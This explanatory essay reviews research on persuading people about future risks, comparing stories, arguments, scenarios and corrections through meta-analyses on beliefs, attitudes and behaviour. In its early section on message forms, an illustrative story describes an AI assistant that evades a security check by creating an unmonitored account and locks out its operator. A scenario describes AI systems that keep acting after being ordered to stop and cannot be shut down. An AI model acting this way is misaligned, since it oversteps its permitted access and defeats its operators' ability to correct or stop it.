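# Persuading people about the future: stories, arguments and resistance to correction

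## What does it mean to persuade someone about the future?

Persuasion is the attempt to change what another person thinks, feels or does with a message, without force or payment. Most research on it is about present matters, such as health advice or politicians' claims. Persuasion about the future concerns events that have not happened and may never happen, such as a climate catastrophe, the next pandemic, or an AI system that people cannot control. To change someone's view of such events, a person can tell a story, give reasons, describe how events might unfold, or tell the other person that she is mistaken. The research on these options comes from several fields that sometimes use the same words differently, so the terms need defining first.

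The example throughout is a listener who works in an insurance office, uses a chatbot to draft letters, and expects AI to remain an office tool. Loss of control means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people who run them, and those people cannot stop them. She considers this science fiction. A friend who takes the risk seriously wants to change her mind.

### Belief, attitude, intention and behaviour

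"Changing her mind" could mean four different things, which researchers measure separately. A belief is what a person thinks is true or likely, in this case how likely the listener thinks loss of control is. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable judgement of something, such as her support for stricter rules on AI companies. An intention is what she says she will do, such as write to her member of parliament. Behaviour is what she actually does, such as send the letter.

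A message can change what people believe without changing whom they support. During the 2016 US presidential campaign, Donald Trump described a country of rising violent crime, although FBI statistics showed a long decline. In *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, Nyhan, Porter and colleagues gave some participants a news article with his claims and others the same article with the FBI figures added. On a five-point scale on which higher numbers mean a stronger belief that crime had risen, Trump's supporters averaged 4.17 without the figures and 3.31 with them. Their opinion of Trump did not measurably change. A second experiment, run on the night of a televised debate, tested a claim about jobs. Beliefs about unemployment again became more accurate, but vote choice had not changed five days later. Whether such a correction succeeds depends on whether its aim is to inform people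 or to change their votes.

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), the largest comparison across outcomes, tested eleven messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A different one worked best for each outcome that improved. An exercise that made climate change feel closer increased belief the most, by 2.3 points on a scale of 100. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation increased policy support the most (2.6 points), and stirring up negative emotions most increased willingness to share climate information on social media (12.1%). To measure behaviour, the study let participants work through pages of a tedious number-screening task, with each page funding a real tree. None of the eleven increased the number of pages completed, and several, including the exercise on closeness, appeared to reduce it. Those also took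 the longest, so some participants may have run out of time. After adjusting for time, the researchers found that five other messages increased tree planting, but some of the negative effects remained.

A strong effect on attitudes does not predict a strong effect on behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 people, in which conversational AI models changed people's opinions and also got them to sign real petitions or give money to charity. However, it found no evidence that the two effects were correlated. Supplying information drove the change in attitudes but did not appear to drive the change in behaviour. Results on what people think about AI risk are therefore weak evidence of what they will do about it.

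### One message in four forms

Suppose the friend wants to convey that an AI system with wide access to a firm's computers could act in ways its operators do not want and cannot stop. He can express this one idea in at least four ways.

An argument is a claim supported by stated reasons, statistics or expert testimony, without a plot. For example, someone warning about AI might say, "Firms are giving AI systems longer tasks, wider access and fewer checks. A system can complete a task in a way nobody intended. If it has enough access and few enough checks, nobody may be able to stop it in time."

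A narrative, or story, is an account of particular characters and connected events, true or invented. For example: "On Friday evening Maria told the firm's AI assistant to close the accounts by Monday. A security check kept interrupting the job, so the assistant set up a second account that the check did not cover. On Sunday Maria tried to stop the assistant, but her password no longer worked." The listener has to draw the conclusion herself, because none of these events is offered as a reason for it. If the story works, she may become absorbed in it, a state psychologists call transportation.

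A scenario is a story about how the future could unfold, offered as a possibility rather than as fiction. For example, someone might say, "By 2030 most insurers let AI systems handle claims from start to finish. Competition pushes them to drop the human checks. In 2032 several systems keep paying out after their operators order them to stop, and the operators find they cannot shut the systems down without shutting down their companies." The dates and the chain of causes make this look like a forecast, though the speaker may think this exact sequence very unlikely.

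A correction is a message that says a belief is false or mistaken and gives the right information. Someone might say, "You're wrong that this is science fiction. An AI system with wide access could act against its operators' wishes, and they might not be able to stop it." This is worded as a correction, but it is harder to tell whether it contains "right information" in the sense that the FBI figures did, a question discussed below.

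Real messages mix these forms. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people work with an AI system to write stories about their own lives under different policy futures. Each text has a main character and a plot, and also describes a possible future. The word "narrative" is also ambiguous. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, use it for an interpretation of where AI's dangers lie, which needs no characters or plot. Their findings are about which risks a message stresses, so they are not evidence for or against storytelling.

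### Why a forecast is a different thing to correct

To decide which statements it can rate as true or false, the American fact-checking site PolitiFact asks whether a statement is "rooted in a fact that is verifiable" (Adair 2013, *Principles of PolitiFact*). By most accounts, predictions fail that test. Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, object to fact-checkers who label predictions accurate or inaccurate before the events have occurred. Uscinski (2015), replying to a critic in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, again distinguishes verifiable facts from unverifiable claims about the future.

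In *Checking PolitiFact's Fact-Checks*, Nieminen and Sankari (2021) give the philosophical reason why predictions are uncheckable. Under the correspondence theory of truth, a claim is true if it matches how things are, and a claim about the future has nothing to match yet. They grant that another theory of truth might give other criteria. In a random sample of 858 PolitiFact checks, they judged that 92 (11%) rated uncheckable statements, including vague claims and opinions as well as predictions.

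Much of what surrounds a forecast can be checked, even though the forecast itself cannot. In September 2009, Barack Obama said that the White Sox, a Chicago baseball team, could "mathematically" still reach the playoffs, and PolitiFact rated the remark as true. Arithmetic could settle that claim from the league table at the time, but it could not settle whether the team would get there. Nieminen and Sankari likewise accept a check that establishes only that somebody has published a certain estimate.

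The listener's forecast has no answer yet, and it is also a probability. If she puts the chance of losing control of AI within twenty years at 2% and her friend puts it at 30%, twenty years without a loss of control would refute neither figure. A weather forecaster makes hundreds of forecasts, so anyone can count how often it rained on the days she gave a 30% chance, but there is no such series for loss of control.

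The outcome also depends on what people do in the meantime, including what they do because of the forecast. A warning may turn out false because governments acted on it. Survey questions have to account for this. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked an audience for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. They told respondents to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Without that clause, someone who expects strict regulation and someone who thinks the technology is harmless could give the same low number for different reasons.

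The experts disagree. Kestin and Soares cite a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers answered a similar question, without the added assumption. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, which implies that a minority gave much higher figures than the rest. No agency has a correct figure to check these answers against, as the FBI does for crime.

"You are wrong" therefore means something different about a forecast than it does in a fact-check. A fact-checker can point to a record that exists whatever either party thinks. Someone who tells a friend that her forecast is wrong may mean that she has a present fact wrong. If she believes that no AI researcher takes loss of control seriously, he can correct her in the ordinary sense by citing the 2023 survey. He may also mean that her reasoning has a gap, for instance that she infers from today's chatbots what systems will do in ten years.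 Often, though, he means only that her probability is lower than his. That is a disagreement between two judgements, and if he presents it as a correction, she may reasonably ask what entitles him to correct her. She may also feel pushed, and the urge to push back, which psychologists call reactance, could make things worse.

Some studies combine beliefs about facts and forecasts in one measure. *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide* measures belief in climate change by averaging responses to four statements. One, that human activities are causing climate change, is a claim about the present. Another, that action is necessary to avoid a global catastrophe, is a conditional forecast. A rise in the average therefore does not by itself show that anyone changed their forecast.

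### How researchers tell whether a message worked

The basic tool for measuring persuasion is a control group, which answers the same questions without having received the message. In the crime experiment the control group read an article about birdwatching, and in the climate study it read a passage from a literary text. Researchers assign the texts at random, so the groups should otherwise be alike, and a difference in their answers can be attributed to the message.

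Two numbers express the size of that difference. The first, r, is the correlation between receiving a message and the outcome. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that people who got the message answered no differently, on average, from those who did not. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, pooled earlier studies of stories and found an r of .17 for beliefs, .19 for attitudes, .17 for intentions and .23 for behaviours. The figure for behaviours comes from only five studies. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in answers that is associated with the message, which is about 3% for an r of .17.

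The other number, d, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. For groups of equal size, d = 2r / √(1 − r²), so an r of .17 is a d of about 0.35. If answers follow a bell curve, the average person who received the message scores higher than about 64 of every 100 people who did not, compared with 50 if the message had no effect. A shift of this size is easy to miss in any one listener but can still matter across a population.

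The measured effect of a story depends on what it is compared with. In the study by Ashkinaze and colleagues, stories raised psychological closeness, the sense that a risk is near to oneself, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations in two policy areas when compared with a vignette (a short prepared text). Compared with a group that wrote about something unrelated, the effects were 0.80 and 0.90. The stories also shifted attitudes on satellite cybersecurity, by 0.54 and 0.67 against the two comparisons, but had much less effect on attitudes to science funding, where the shifts were 0.16 and 0.10 and the 0.10 was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

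Many surveys on AI risk have no control group. Kestin and Soares surveyed an audience at Harvard before and after an hour-long event at which Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Among the 89 people whose answers they could match, the mean risk estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered theirs and the rest did not change. The talk may well have caused the rise, but without a control group we cannot tell how much of the rise was due to it.

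People's answers also change for reasons other than persuasion. *Quasi-Experimental Research*, a chapter of a methods textbook, cites a review in which depressed patients on waiting lists improved by 10 to 15% before any treatment. In a before-and-after study, that improvement would have looked like an effect of the treatment. *Threats to Validity*, a university handout, gives the hypothetical example of a trial of army recruitment methods in 2001, during which the attacks on the World Trade Center increase enlistment. An outside event is unlikely to affect answers during a one-hour lecture. Social pressure is more likely to, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who have just heard the case for alarm may feel they ought to report more of it. Asking a second audience the same question before and after an unrelated lecture would have shown how much answers change when a question is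 repeated, but it would not have removed that pressure.

Comparison with a control group can also show how a message failed. The message may produce no change, as with opinions of Trump, though "no change" usually means none large enough to detect. Among his supporters, the estimated effects on a five-point scale were −0.10 and −0.21 in two samples, both too imprecise to distinguish from zero. It may produce partial change, as when his supporters moved a good way but were still, at 3.31 on average, in the upper half of the scale. Or it may move people in the opposite direction. In the climate study, the message built on negative emotions reduced policy support among people who began with low or moderate belief. *Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations* reports that an appeal to work together made people more willing to post about the climate but less inclined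 to plant trees. The term "backfire effect" refers to a narrower case, in which a correction strengthens the false belief it was meant to remove.

### Persuaded or better informed

Persuading someone is a different aim from making her beliefs more accurate, and we need to know the right answer to tell whether a change in belief was an improvement. The FBI figures provided that answer, so we know the drop from 4.17 to 3.31 was an improvement. After the Harvard event, the audience's estimate was further from the researchers' median of 5% than before, and average confidence had risen from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. We can't check either group's estimate yet, so perhaps the researchers were too calm in 2023, or perhaps the audience left too alarmed.

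The friend faces the same problem on a smaller scale. With a gripping enough story, he might raise the listener's probability from 2% to 90%, well above the estimates of most researchers in that survey. Or he could barely change her number but help her understand how far the experts disagree and which assumption about future AI systems her own forecast depends on. In a study that recorded only her probability, the second conversation would look like a failure.

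## How does a story change what people believe?

The story about Maria and the AI assistant contains no arguments, and its invented events are not evidence about real firms. If a listener still comes away with a higher estimate of the risk, she probably didn't reach it by weighing arguments. Psychologists usually explain this by saying that people absorbed in a story check its claims less than they would if a friend tried to convince them of the same thing.

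### From absorption to belief

Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, call this absorption "transportation" and describe it as a combination of attention, imagery and feeling. They took the metaphor from the psychologist Richard Gerrig, who compared a reader to a traveller who leaves home, loses sight of part of it and returns somewhat changed.

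The story first absorbs the listener's attention. She pictures the office on a Friday evening and stops noticing the room she is sitting in. While she follows the events, she less easily recalls facts from outside the story, such as that her own chatbot has never opened an account for anyone. Picturing the events also brings feelings, and she may worry about what Maria will find on Sunday even though she knows Maria does not exist. She may also identify with Maria, temporarily taking on her perspective and goals and becoming less aware of herself. All this leaves her with little attention or desire for counterarguing, which means raising objections as she listens. When the story ends, she is more willing to believe what it implied, for instance that an AI system can work around a security check.

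Identification and transportation often occur together, but Green and Appel (2024) treat them as distinct in *Narrative Transportation*, and several studies they cite found that identification can change attitudes. Absorption may also change beliefs in ways other than reducing counterarguing. Green and Brock suggest that events in a story can feel like direct experience, which is a powerful source of attitudes, and that people give weight to the experiences of characters they like.

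Later research has complicated the idea that an absorbed reader leaves the real world behind. Green and Appel describe experiments in which viewers' attention to film excerpts rose and fell, peaking at suspenseful moments. In another study they cite, the most absorbed people also thought more about themselves and the real world. Memories that match a story can reinforce its message, while memories that contradict it may make the reader critical and break the absorption. A story about powerful AI could have this second effect on someone whose office chatbot has only ever drafted letters.

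### A murder at a shopping mall

To measure absorption, Green and Brock wrote a scale of 15 statements, such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it". Readers rate each statement from 1 to 7, for a total between 15 and 105.

Their main story, "Murder at the Mall", ran nine pages and was adapted from Sherwin Nuland's book *How We Die*. A college student takes her little sister Katie to a mall, where a psychiatric patient stabs the girl to death. To check that the scale responded to the story, the researchers wrote another version in which a clown blowing bubbles makes Katie giggle. The murder version scored 73.94 on average, and the clown version scored 62.31.

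In the first experiment, 97 students read about the murder and then answered questions about things the story implies but doesn't state, including how often stabbings happen, whether psychiatric patients should be allowed out unsupervised, and whether people get what they deserve. The more absorbed half of the readers thought violence was more frequent than the less absorbed half did, scoring 11.35 against 10.26 on an index built from two questions with eight answer options each. They also favoured tighter restrictions on patients, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance, and the difference on justice was not reliable. When Green and Brock pooled this experiment with two others that used the same story, the more absorbed readers' beliefs were closer to the story on every measure.

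The researchers also looked for signs of counterarguing. The standard method is to have people list their thoughts and count the favourable and unfavourable ones, but it failed here because readers wrote things like "Horrifying", which is neither for nor against any claim. So in the second experiment they asked 69 students to go back through the text and circle "false notes", meaning anything that contradicted a fact or did not make sense. The more absorbed readers circled 4.13 false notes on average, while the less absorbed readers circled 10.52.

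This fits the idea that absorption suppresses doubt, but noticing false notes could also make it harder for a reader to become absorbed. The students did the circling after they finished reading, so the task did not record what they objected to while reading.

### Fact, fiction and false facts

Some students saw "Murder at the Mall" presented as a newspaper report, and others saw it presented as a short story from a fiction magazine. The third experiment, with 274 students, added a group who read that it was a doctor's dream. The label made no reliable difference to how absorbed readers became or, across the full samples, to what they believed afterwards.

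In Green and Brock's first experiment, about a third of readers got the label wrong or said they did not know it, so the label may have had no effect because many readers had not noticed it. For their fourth experiment, which used a different story, Green and Brock made students mark whether the text was fact or fiction before reading it. Afterwards only 11 of 165 gave a wrong answer or could not say, and the label still had no detectable effect. An experiment of that size could miss a small difference, but inattention is an unlikely explanation for the result.

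When readers of "Murder at the Mall" misremembered whether the story had been labeled fact or fiction, they most often remembered fiction as fact. Green and Brock suggest that memories of real events tend to be concrete, and that a vivid story leaves concrete memories too.

Fiction can change what people believe about the real world, although some early research suggested that people keep what they learn from fiction separate from what they know. In 1991 Gerrig and Deborah Prentice studied general claims that appear in a story but whose truth doesn't depend on it. As Green and Brock report, readers seemed to add such claims to their real-world knowledge, even false ones such as "mental illness is contagious". Later experiments by several groups also found that fiction changed beliefs. A possible explanation is the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's proposal that people believe what they read or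 hear by default and that disbelieving it takes additional effort. An absorbed reader may be unwilling to interrupt the story to make that effort.

The listener may well come away believing that office AI systems can create user accounts for themselves, even though she won't think Maria is real, because the plot needs that general claim about the world. She would learn it in the same way whether it was true of the systems firms use or the friend made it up to keep the plot moving. If it was made up, she now has a false belief and no reason to remember where it came from.

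### What the story switches off

For decades the leading account of persuasion was Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model. Under this model, people who are willing and able to think about a message weigh its arguments, while others rely on shortcuts, such as whether the speaker seems to be an expert. Stories fit the model poorly, because an absorbed reader may be concentrating hard on something that is not an argument.

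Slater and Rouner (2002), in *Entertainment-Education and Elaboration Likelihood*, adapted the model to entertainment-education, which puts health or social messages into popular entertainment such as soap operas. In their version, absorption in the plot and responses to the characters suppress counterarguing when the implied message goes against what the audience believes. They also expect a person's involvement with the topic to matter less than it does with an argument. Someone with no interest in AI policy might sit through the story of Maria's weekend even if she would not read an article on the subject.

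Emily Moyer-Gusé's entertainment overcoming resistance model (2008) covers other kinds of resistance besides counterarguing, including reactance (the urge to push back), avoidance of unwelcome messages, and the feeling that bad things happen to other people. Each kind is supposed to be reduced by different features of a story. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) summarises two of these links. A person absorbed in a plot may not notice that anyone is trying to persuade her, so she feels no urge to push back. Involvement with a character creates connection and trust, which make a message easier to accept even when it conflicts with her views.

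The two models overlap, but they differ on why the listener doesn't object. In Slater and Rouner's model, it is because she is occupied with Maria. Moyer-Gusé's model adds that she may not want to object, since nobody is telling her what to think. Suppose the friend ends his story with "so you have to support a ban". That sentence should weaken the story's effect only a little if all that mattered was how occupied she was during the story, but it could undo much of the effect if it also mattered that she didn't feel pushed.

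Stories meet slightly less resistance, on average, than other kinds of message. Ratcliff and Sun (2020), in *Overcoming resistance through narratives*, pooled nine experiments comparing the two and found that stories produced less resistance (d = −0.213, r = −.107). At that effect size, the average person who received a story resisted less than about 58 of every 100 people who received another kind of message. They also pooled 25 studies of engagement and found that people who were more engaged with a story tended to resist less (r = −.131), though engagement accounted for less than 2% of the variation in resistance.

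The nine experiments are the stronger evidence because they compared the two kinds of message directly. In the correlational studies, engagement may have lowered resistance, or people who disliked the message may have refused to engage. Neither set of studies shows that lower resistance changes beliefs, since a person can raise no objections to a story and still not change her mind.

Less scrutiny may not always help the persuader. *Strategic Storytelling* reports three experiments in which combining facts with a story could strengthen or weaken persuasion. This could happen if absorption in a story keeps people from examining what they hear. That should protect weak claims from criticism, but it could also stop people from noticing that a claim is well supported, so good evidence might be less persuasive inside a story.

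### Does absorption cause the change?

Researchers can randomly assign people to read a story or an argument, but not to be absorbed in it, so they usually measure absorption with a questionnaire afterwards. A link between absorption and beliefs could therefore have other explanations. For example, readers who already think the world is violent might find a murder story more gripping and also describe the world as more violent afterwards, even if the story didn't change their beliefs.

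Green and Brock tested that possibility with 50 students whose beliefs they had recorded five to nine weeks before the reading. The students' earlier beliefs did not predict who became absorbed, but absorption predicted changes in their answers to the questions about patients and justice. Prior beliefs are therefore a less likely explanation, though absorbed readers may differ from others in other ways, such as how carefully they read or how easily they are moved.

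The better test is for experimenters to change how absorbed readers are. In the second experiment, Green and Brock told some students to immerse themselves in the murder story like an actor preparing a role, and told others to look for words too hard for a fourth grader (about ten years old). The instructions had only a marginal effect on absorption. Several students in the word-hunting group said they had been caught up in the story and had failed to do the task.

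For the fourth experiment, the researchers picked a less gripping story, "Two Were Left", in which a starving boy and his dog are stranded on an iceberg and neither attacks the other before a pilot rescues them. This time, hunting for hard words while reading did lower absorption, from 63.81 to 58.97. Students who read normally averaged 4.86 on a seven-point index of beliefs about loyalty and friendship, while those who hunted for hard words averaged 4.65, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. A comparison group of 135 students who had read either no story or an irrelevant one averaged 4.50.

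This experiment is the paper's best evidence that absorption matters, because it randomly assigned people to different ways of reading. But it doesn't isolate absorption. People searching for difficult words also take in less of the story, and the readers assigned to do this scored slightly lower on a test of its content. When Green and Brock adjusted for those scores, the difference in beliefs between the groups was no longer statistically significant (p = .10). It remained significant (p = .04) when they used a different measure of comprehension, based on the thoughts readers listed.

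Researchers often study such a chain with mediation analysis. They estimate how much the type of message changes absorption and how strongly absorption is correlated with the outcome, then multiply the two estimates to get the part of the effect that runs through absorption. Random assignment protects only the first estimate from confounding, because the second is still a correlation between two things measured in the same people.

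Oschatz and Marker used seven studies that compared stories with other messages to estimate how much of a story's persuasive effect comes from transportation, or absorption in the story. Stories raised transportation by 0.21, but transportation was only weakly related to the persuasive outcomes (0.05), so the indirect effect was 0.01. The direct effect was 0.13. The analysis had little statistical power, and they advise caution in interpreting it. Still, if absorption were the main reason stories persuade, it should account for much more than a tenth of the effect. Either the questionnaires measure absorption poorly or stories persuade largely in other ways.

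### Do the effects grow with time?

Markus Appel and Tobias Richter argued in 2007 that fiction becomes more persuasive in the weeks after reading. Psychologists call this kind of delayed increase a sleeper effect. The standard explanation is that people at first discount a message because of its source, and later forget the source but remember the content. With fiction, readers would forget that the content came from a story.

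Later evidence does not show growth, although it addresses a slightly different question. Oschatz and Marker pooled 14 studies that measured people immediately and again 1 to 180 days later, and tested whether the advantage of stories over other messages changed. The advantage was 0.14 standard deviations at first and 0.16 later, a difference well within the margin of error. For fictional stories, where forgetting the source should matter most, it was 0.07 at first and 0.08 later. For beliefs, as opposed to attitudes or intentions, it was 0.02 at first and 0.11 later, and neither estimate was distinguishable from zero.

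Oschatz and Marker conclude that stories and other messages become less persuasive over time at the same rate. But they compared the two only with each other, and the difference between them would also stay constant if both effects had grown equally or neither had changed. Finding out whether a story's own effect grows requires a comparison with people who received no relevant message.

One of their results may even point to a decline, since the advantage of stories was about 0.002 smaller for each extra day of delay. They describe this as close to zero, but over the average delay of 62 days it adds up to roughly 0.12, most of the advantage they found. This is only a hint, because the studies differed in many ways besides the delay. Someone planning to change minds with a story should not count on the effect growing on its own.

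### When people resist a story

If stories persuade by keeping people absorbed and unsuspecting, they should persuade less when something breaks that absorption or reveals their purpose. An implausible plot might break the absorption. In *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, 152 students read about a gay man attending a reunion of his college fraternity, and those who found the story more realistic were also more absorbed in it. A story can seem realistic even if its events never happened, as the experiments with fiction labels show. It is also hard to tell whether realism increased absorption or the reverse, because absorbed readers notice fewer flaws.

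The other candidate is visible persuasive intent, though the case for it rests more on theory. Green and Brock point out that people usually meet stories as entertainment, which gives them little reason to be on guard, whereas nobody suspends disbelief for an advertiser known to make false claims. But the friend and his listener have already argued about AI, so when he starts a story about a woman named Maria and an assistant that will not stop, the listener will probably guess that he is trying to persuade her.

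## Do stories persuade better than arguments and statistics?

Several reviews have pooled the experiments on this question, and their results seem to conflict. One found statistics more persuasive, others found stories more persuasive, and some found that stories worked better for some outcomes and statistics for others. Much of the conflict goes away once we account for what each story was compared with and what the researchers measured afterwards.

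### Better than silence, or better than an argument?

If the friend told some office workers the story about Maria and told others nothing, he would learn whether the story has any effect. To find out whether to use the story or his argument about wide access and missing checks, he would have to give the others the argument, because a story can be more persuasive than saying nothing without being more persuasive than a good argument.

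Rahmani, Montano and colleagues (2025) made both comparisons in *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment*, a meta-analysis, which combines the results of earlier experiments and gives more weight to the more precise ones. It covers 377 findings from 77 experimental comparisons of films, television series and radio dramas, with 24,380 participants. Governments, charities or researchers made some of the stories to change minds, such as a radio programme against violence towards women. Others, such as the *Hunger Games* films, were ordinary entertainment.

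Compared with no message or an unrelated one, the stories moved people an average of 0.236 standard deviations in the intended direction, and 0.316 for beliefs alone. But compared with a non-story message with equivalent content, their estimated effect on beliefs was only 0.008, so a plain presentation of the same content may have changed beliefs about as much.

The evidence for that second half is thin, because only 14 of the 77 comparisons set a story against an equivalent message. The 95% confidence interval for beliefs (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) runs from −0.322 to 0.339, so either form could have a moderate advantage that these experiments were too few to detect. For all outcomes together, the estimate favored stories by 0.231, but its interval also includes zero (−0.133 to 0.595). More of these findings concerned attitudes than any other outcome, and the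 estimate for attitudes was 0.444, with a very wide interval (−0.541 to 1.429).

The two overall figures are almost identical, 0.236 compared with no message and 0.231 compared with an equivalent message without a story. This doesn't show that messages without a story have no effect, because the two figures come from different experiments and the second is too imprecise to subtract from the first.

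Braddock and Dillard's meta-analysis found correlations of .17 to .23, the largest in this literature, but Rahmani and colleagues classify it as a comparison with control conditions. It is good evidence that stories persuade, but it doesn't show whether the friend's argument would have worked just as well.

### How large is an r of .17?

An r of .17 is equivalent to a d of about 0.35. If we picked one person at random from the story group and one from the control group, the person from the story group would give the answer closer to the story's message about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the story had no effect.

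The calculation divides d by √2 because the gap between two random people varies more than one person's score does. That gives 0.35 / 1.41, or about 0.25, and roughly 60% of a bell curve lies below a point 0.25 standard deviations above its centre. The earlier figure of 64 in 100 describes the same effect but compares the average member of the story group with the whole control group.

Shen, Sheer and Li (2015), in *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, pooled 25 studies with 9,330 participants and found an effect of r = .063 (d of about 0.13). With an effect of that size, there is a 54% chance that a randomly chosen person who received a story is more persuaded than a randomly chosen person who didn't.

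An experiment needs about 1,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this small. The studies that Shen and colleagues pooled had fewer than 400 participants each on average. Experiments of that size will often miss a small difference between a story and an argument, and some will find a difference in the wrong direction by chance, so people can cite single studies for either side.

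### The meta-analyses side by side

In 1997, Mike Allen and Raymond Preiss pooled early experiments that compared stories with statistics and found statistics slightly more persuasive (r = .101). *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (Zebregs, van den Putte and colleagues, 2015) made the same comparison for health messages but analysed beliefs, attitudes and intentions separately. Oschatz and Marker, whose work on delayed effects is covered in the discussion of absorption, compared stories with any message that explained or instructed without telling a story. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025) looked at messages about the environment.

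Each percentage in the table is converted from a published effect. It is the chance that a random person who received the story scores higher than a random person from the comparison group, so 50% means no difference.

| Meta-analysis | What the story competed with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Braddock and Dillard | Control conditions | Stories ahead: beliefs r = .17 (60%), attitudes .19 (61%), intentions .17 (60%), behaviours .23 (63%) |
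| Rahmani and colleagues, main analysis | No message or an unrelated one | Stories ahead: d = 0.236 (57%) |
| Allen and Preiss | Statistics | Statistics ahead: r = .101 (44%) |
| Shen and colleagues | Non-story health messages | Stories ahead: r = .063 (54%) |
| Zebregs and colleagues | Statistics in health messages | Statistics ahead for beliefs and attitudes, stories ahead for intentions |
| Oschatz and Marker, immediate effects | Non-story messages, mostly on health | Stories ahead: d = 0.14 (54%), but no detectable difference for beliefs |
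| Choi and colleagues | Statistics in environmental messages | Stories raised risk perception and intentions, statistics affected attitudes under some conditions |
| Rahmani and colleagues, secondary analysis | Non-story messages with equivalent content | No reliable difference: d = 0.231 (56%), interval includes zero |

The largest effects are in the top two rows, where the story was not compared with a real alternative. The differences in the other rows are small and are not all in the same direction.

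### Beliefs, attitudes and intentions

Stories have their most consistent advantage in influencing people's intentions. Zebregs and colleagues found that stories influenced intentions more than statistics did, and Oschatz and Marker found the same advantage over non-story messages in general (d = 0.16). Choi and colleagues also found that stories increased people's intentions to act. The estimate by Rahmani and colleagues is in the same direction, but it is smaller (0.107) and indistinguishable from zero.

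None of the head-to-head comparisons found that stories had a reliable advantage in changing beliefs. Zebregs and colleagues found that statistics changed beliefs more, and Oschatz and Marker found a difference of 0.02, which is close to zero. The one possible exception is that stories raised risk perception in the environmental studies. But researchers use that term both for how likely people think a harm is and for how much it worries them, and a story could make people more worried without changing how likely they think the harm is.

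The reviews disagree most about attitudes. Zebregs and colleagues found that statistics had the stronger influence, while Oschatz and Marker found that stories did, by 0.17. One possible reason is that the reviews compared stories with different kinds of message. Oschatz and Marker's definition of non-story messages includes brochures in a doctor's office and teaching material for school drug programmes, many of which presumably contain no striking figures. Stories might well be more persuasive than dull material of that kind but less persuasive than good statistics.

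Zebregs and colleagues explain their pattern as a match between the type of evidence and the type of outcome. They argue that statistics, beliefs and attitudes mostly involve thinking, while stories and intentions have more to do with feeling. This is plausible for beliefs and intentions but less so for attitudes, since disliking something is partly a feeling too. Attitudes are also the outcome on which the other reviews' results don't match theirs.

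This distinction matters more for the friend than the overall averages. The listener's forecast is a belief, and the friend has no good reason to expect Maria's story to change it more than a clear argument would. If he wants the listener to write to her member of parliament, a story may have a small advantage. He might also want her to treat the subject as important, which is a separate outcome. Rahmani and colleagues found only four studies that measured it, all comparing a story with no message or an unrelated one, and the average effect (0.163) was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

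### Print, film and the choice of topic

Shen and colleagues' meta-analysis found significant effects for audio and video stories but not for printed ones. That non-significant result is weak evidence that printed stories, such as short stories about AI, fail to persuade, and other reviews did not find that print does worse. Braddock and Dillard found that the medium made no difference. In Oschatz and Marker's immediate results, print stories had a larger advantage over non-story messages (0.23) than audio and video stories did (0.08), though the difference was within the margin of error.

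The topic may matter more. In Shen and colleagues' pooled studies, stories worked in messages about preventing or detecting illness but had no significant effect in messages about giving something up, such as smoking. Rahmani and colleagues found that stories had a somewhat larger effect on prejudice than on other outcomes, although the difference did not reach the usual threshold for significance (p < .10). They suggest that stories are well suited to reducing prejudice because they let people take the perspective of someone from another group.

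Almost all this research is about health, prejudice and social behaviour. Twelve of Oschatz and Marker's 14 studies were about health. A story about cancer screening involves a real illness and a test the viewer can book, whereas a listener to a story about losing control of AI has to believe in an event nobody has seen. The averages might hold for such stories too, but none of these meta-analyses tested that.

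### How far to trust the averages

Journals publish significant results more readily than null ones, which can inflate the average effect in a meta-analysis. A small study reaches significance only if it happens to find a large effect, so when null results are missing, small published studies tend to report larger effects than big studies do. Rahmani and colleagues checked for that pattern across all 377 findings and found almost no relationship between a study's precision and its effect (slope −0.004, p = .83). They had also searched for unpublished dissertations.

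This is reassuring about the general effect of stories, but less so about how stories compare with arguments, because only 58 of the 377 findings concern that comparison. Oschatz and Marker tested for publication bias only in their delayed results. They found no sign of it (p = .30) but advise caution, and such tests often miss bias when there are as few as 14 studies.

One decision by Rahmani and colleagues may have raised their main estimate. When they couldn't tell which direction of change a story's makers intended, they recorded the size of the effect and ignored its sign. This counts chance movement in either direction as persuasion, so it can only raise the average. They published their data and code but did not preregister their analysis plan.

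The experiment's setting made a larger difference. Compared with no message or an unrelated one, stories had an average effect of 0.322 in laboratories, 0.276 online and 0.112 in field experiments, and the field estimate was not distinguishable from zero. Laboratory and field studies differ in many other ways, including the stories they use, but Rahmani and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same story had a stronger effect in a laboratory-like setting than in the field. This may be because people have fewer distractions in a laboratory than at home, where they can look at their phones.

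The advantage of stories also varies. About 64% of the variation in Oschatz and Marker's immediate results came from real differences between or within studies, not sampling error. Braddock and Dillard likewise concluded that unidentified factors were affecting the results. Each experiment compares one story with one argument, and a well-made example of either can be more persuasive than a poor example of the other. An average advantage of 0.14 therefore helps little in predicting whether Maria's story, as the friend tells it, will persuade better than the argument he has in mind.

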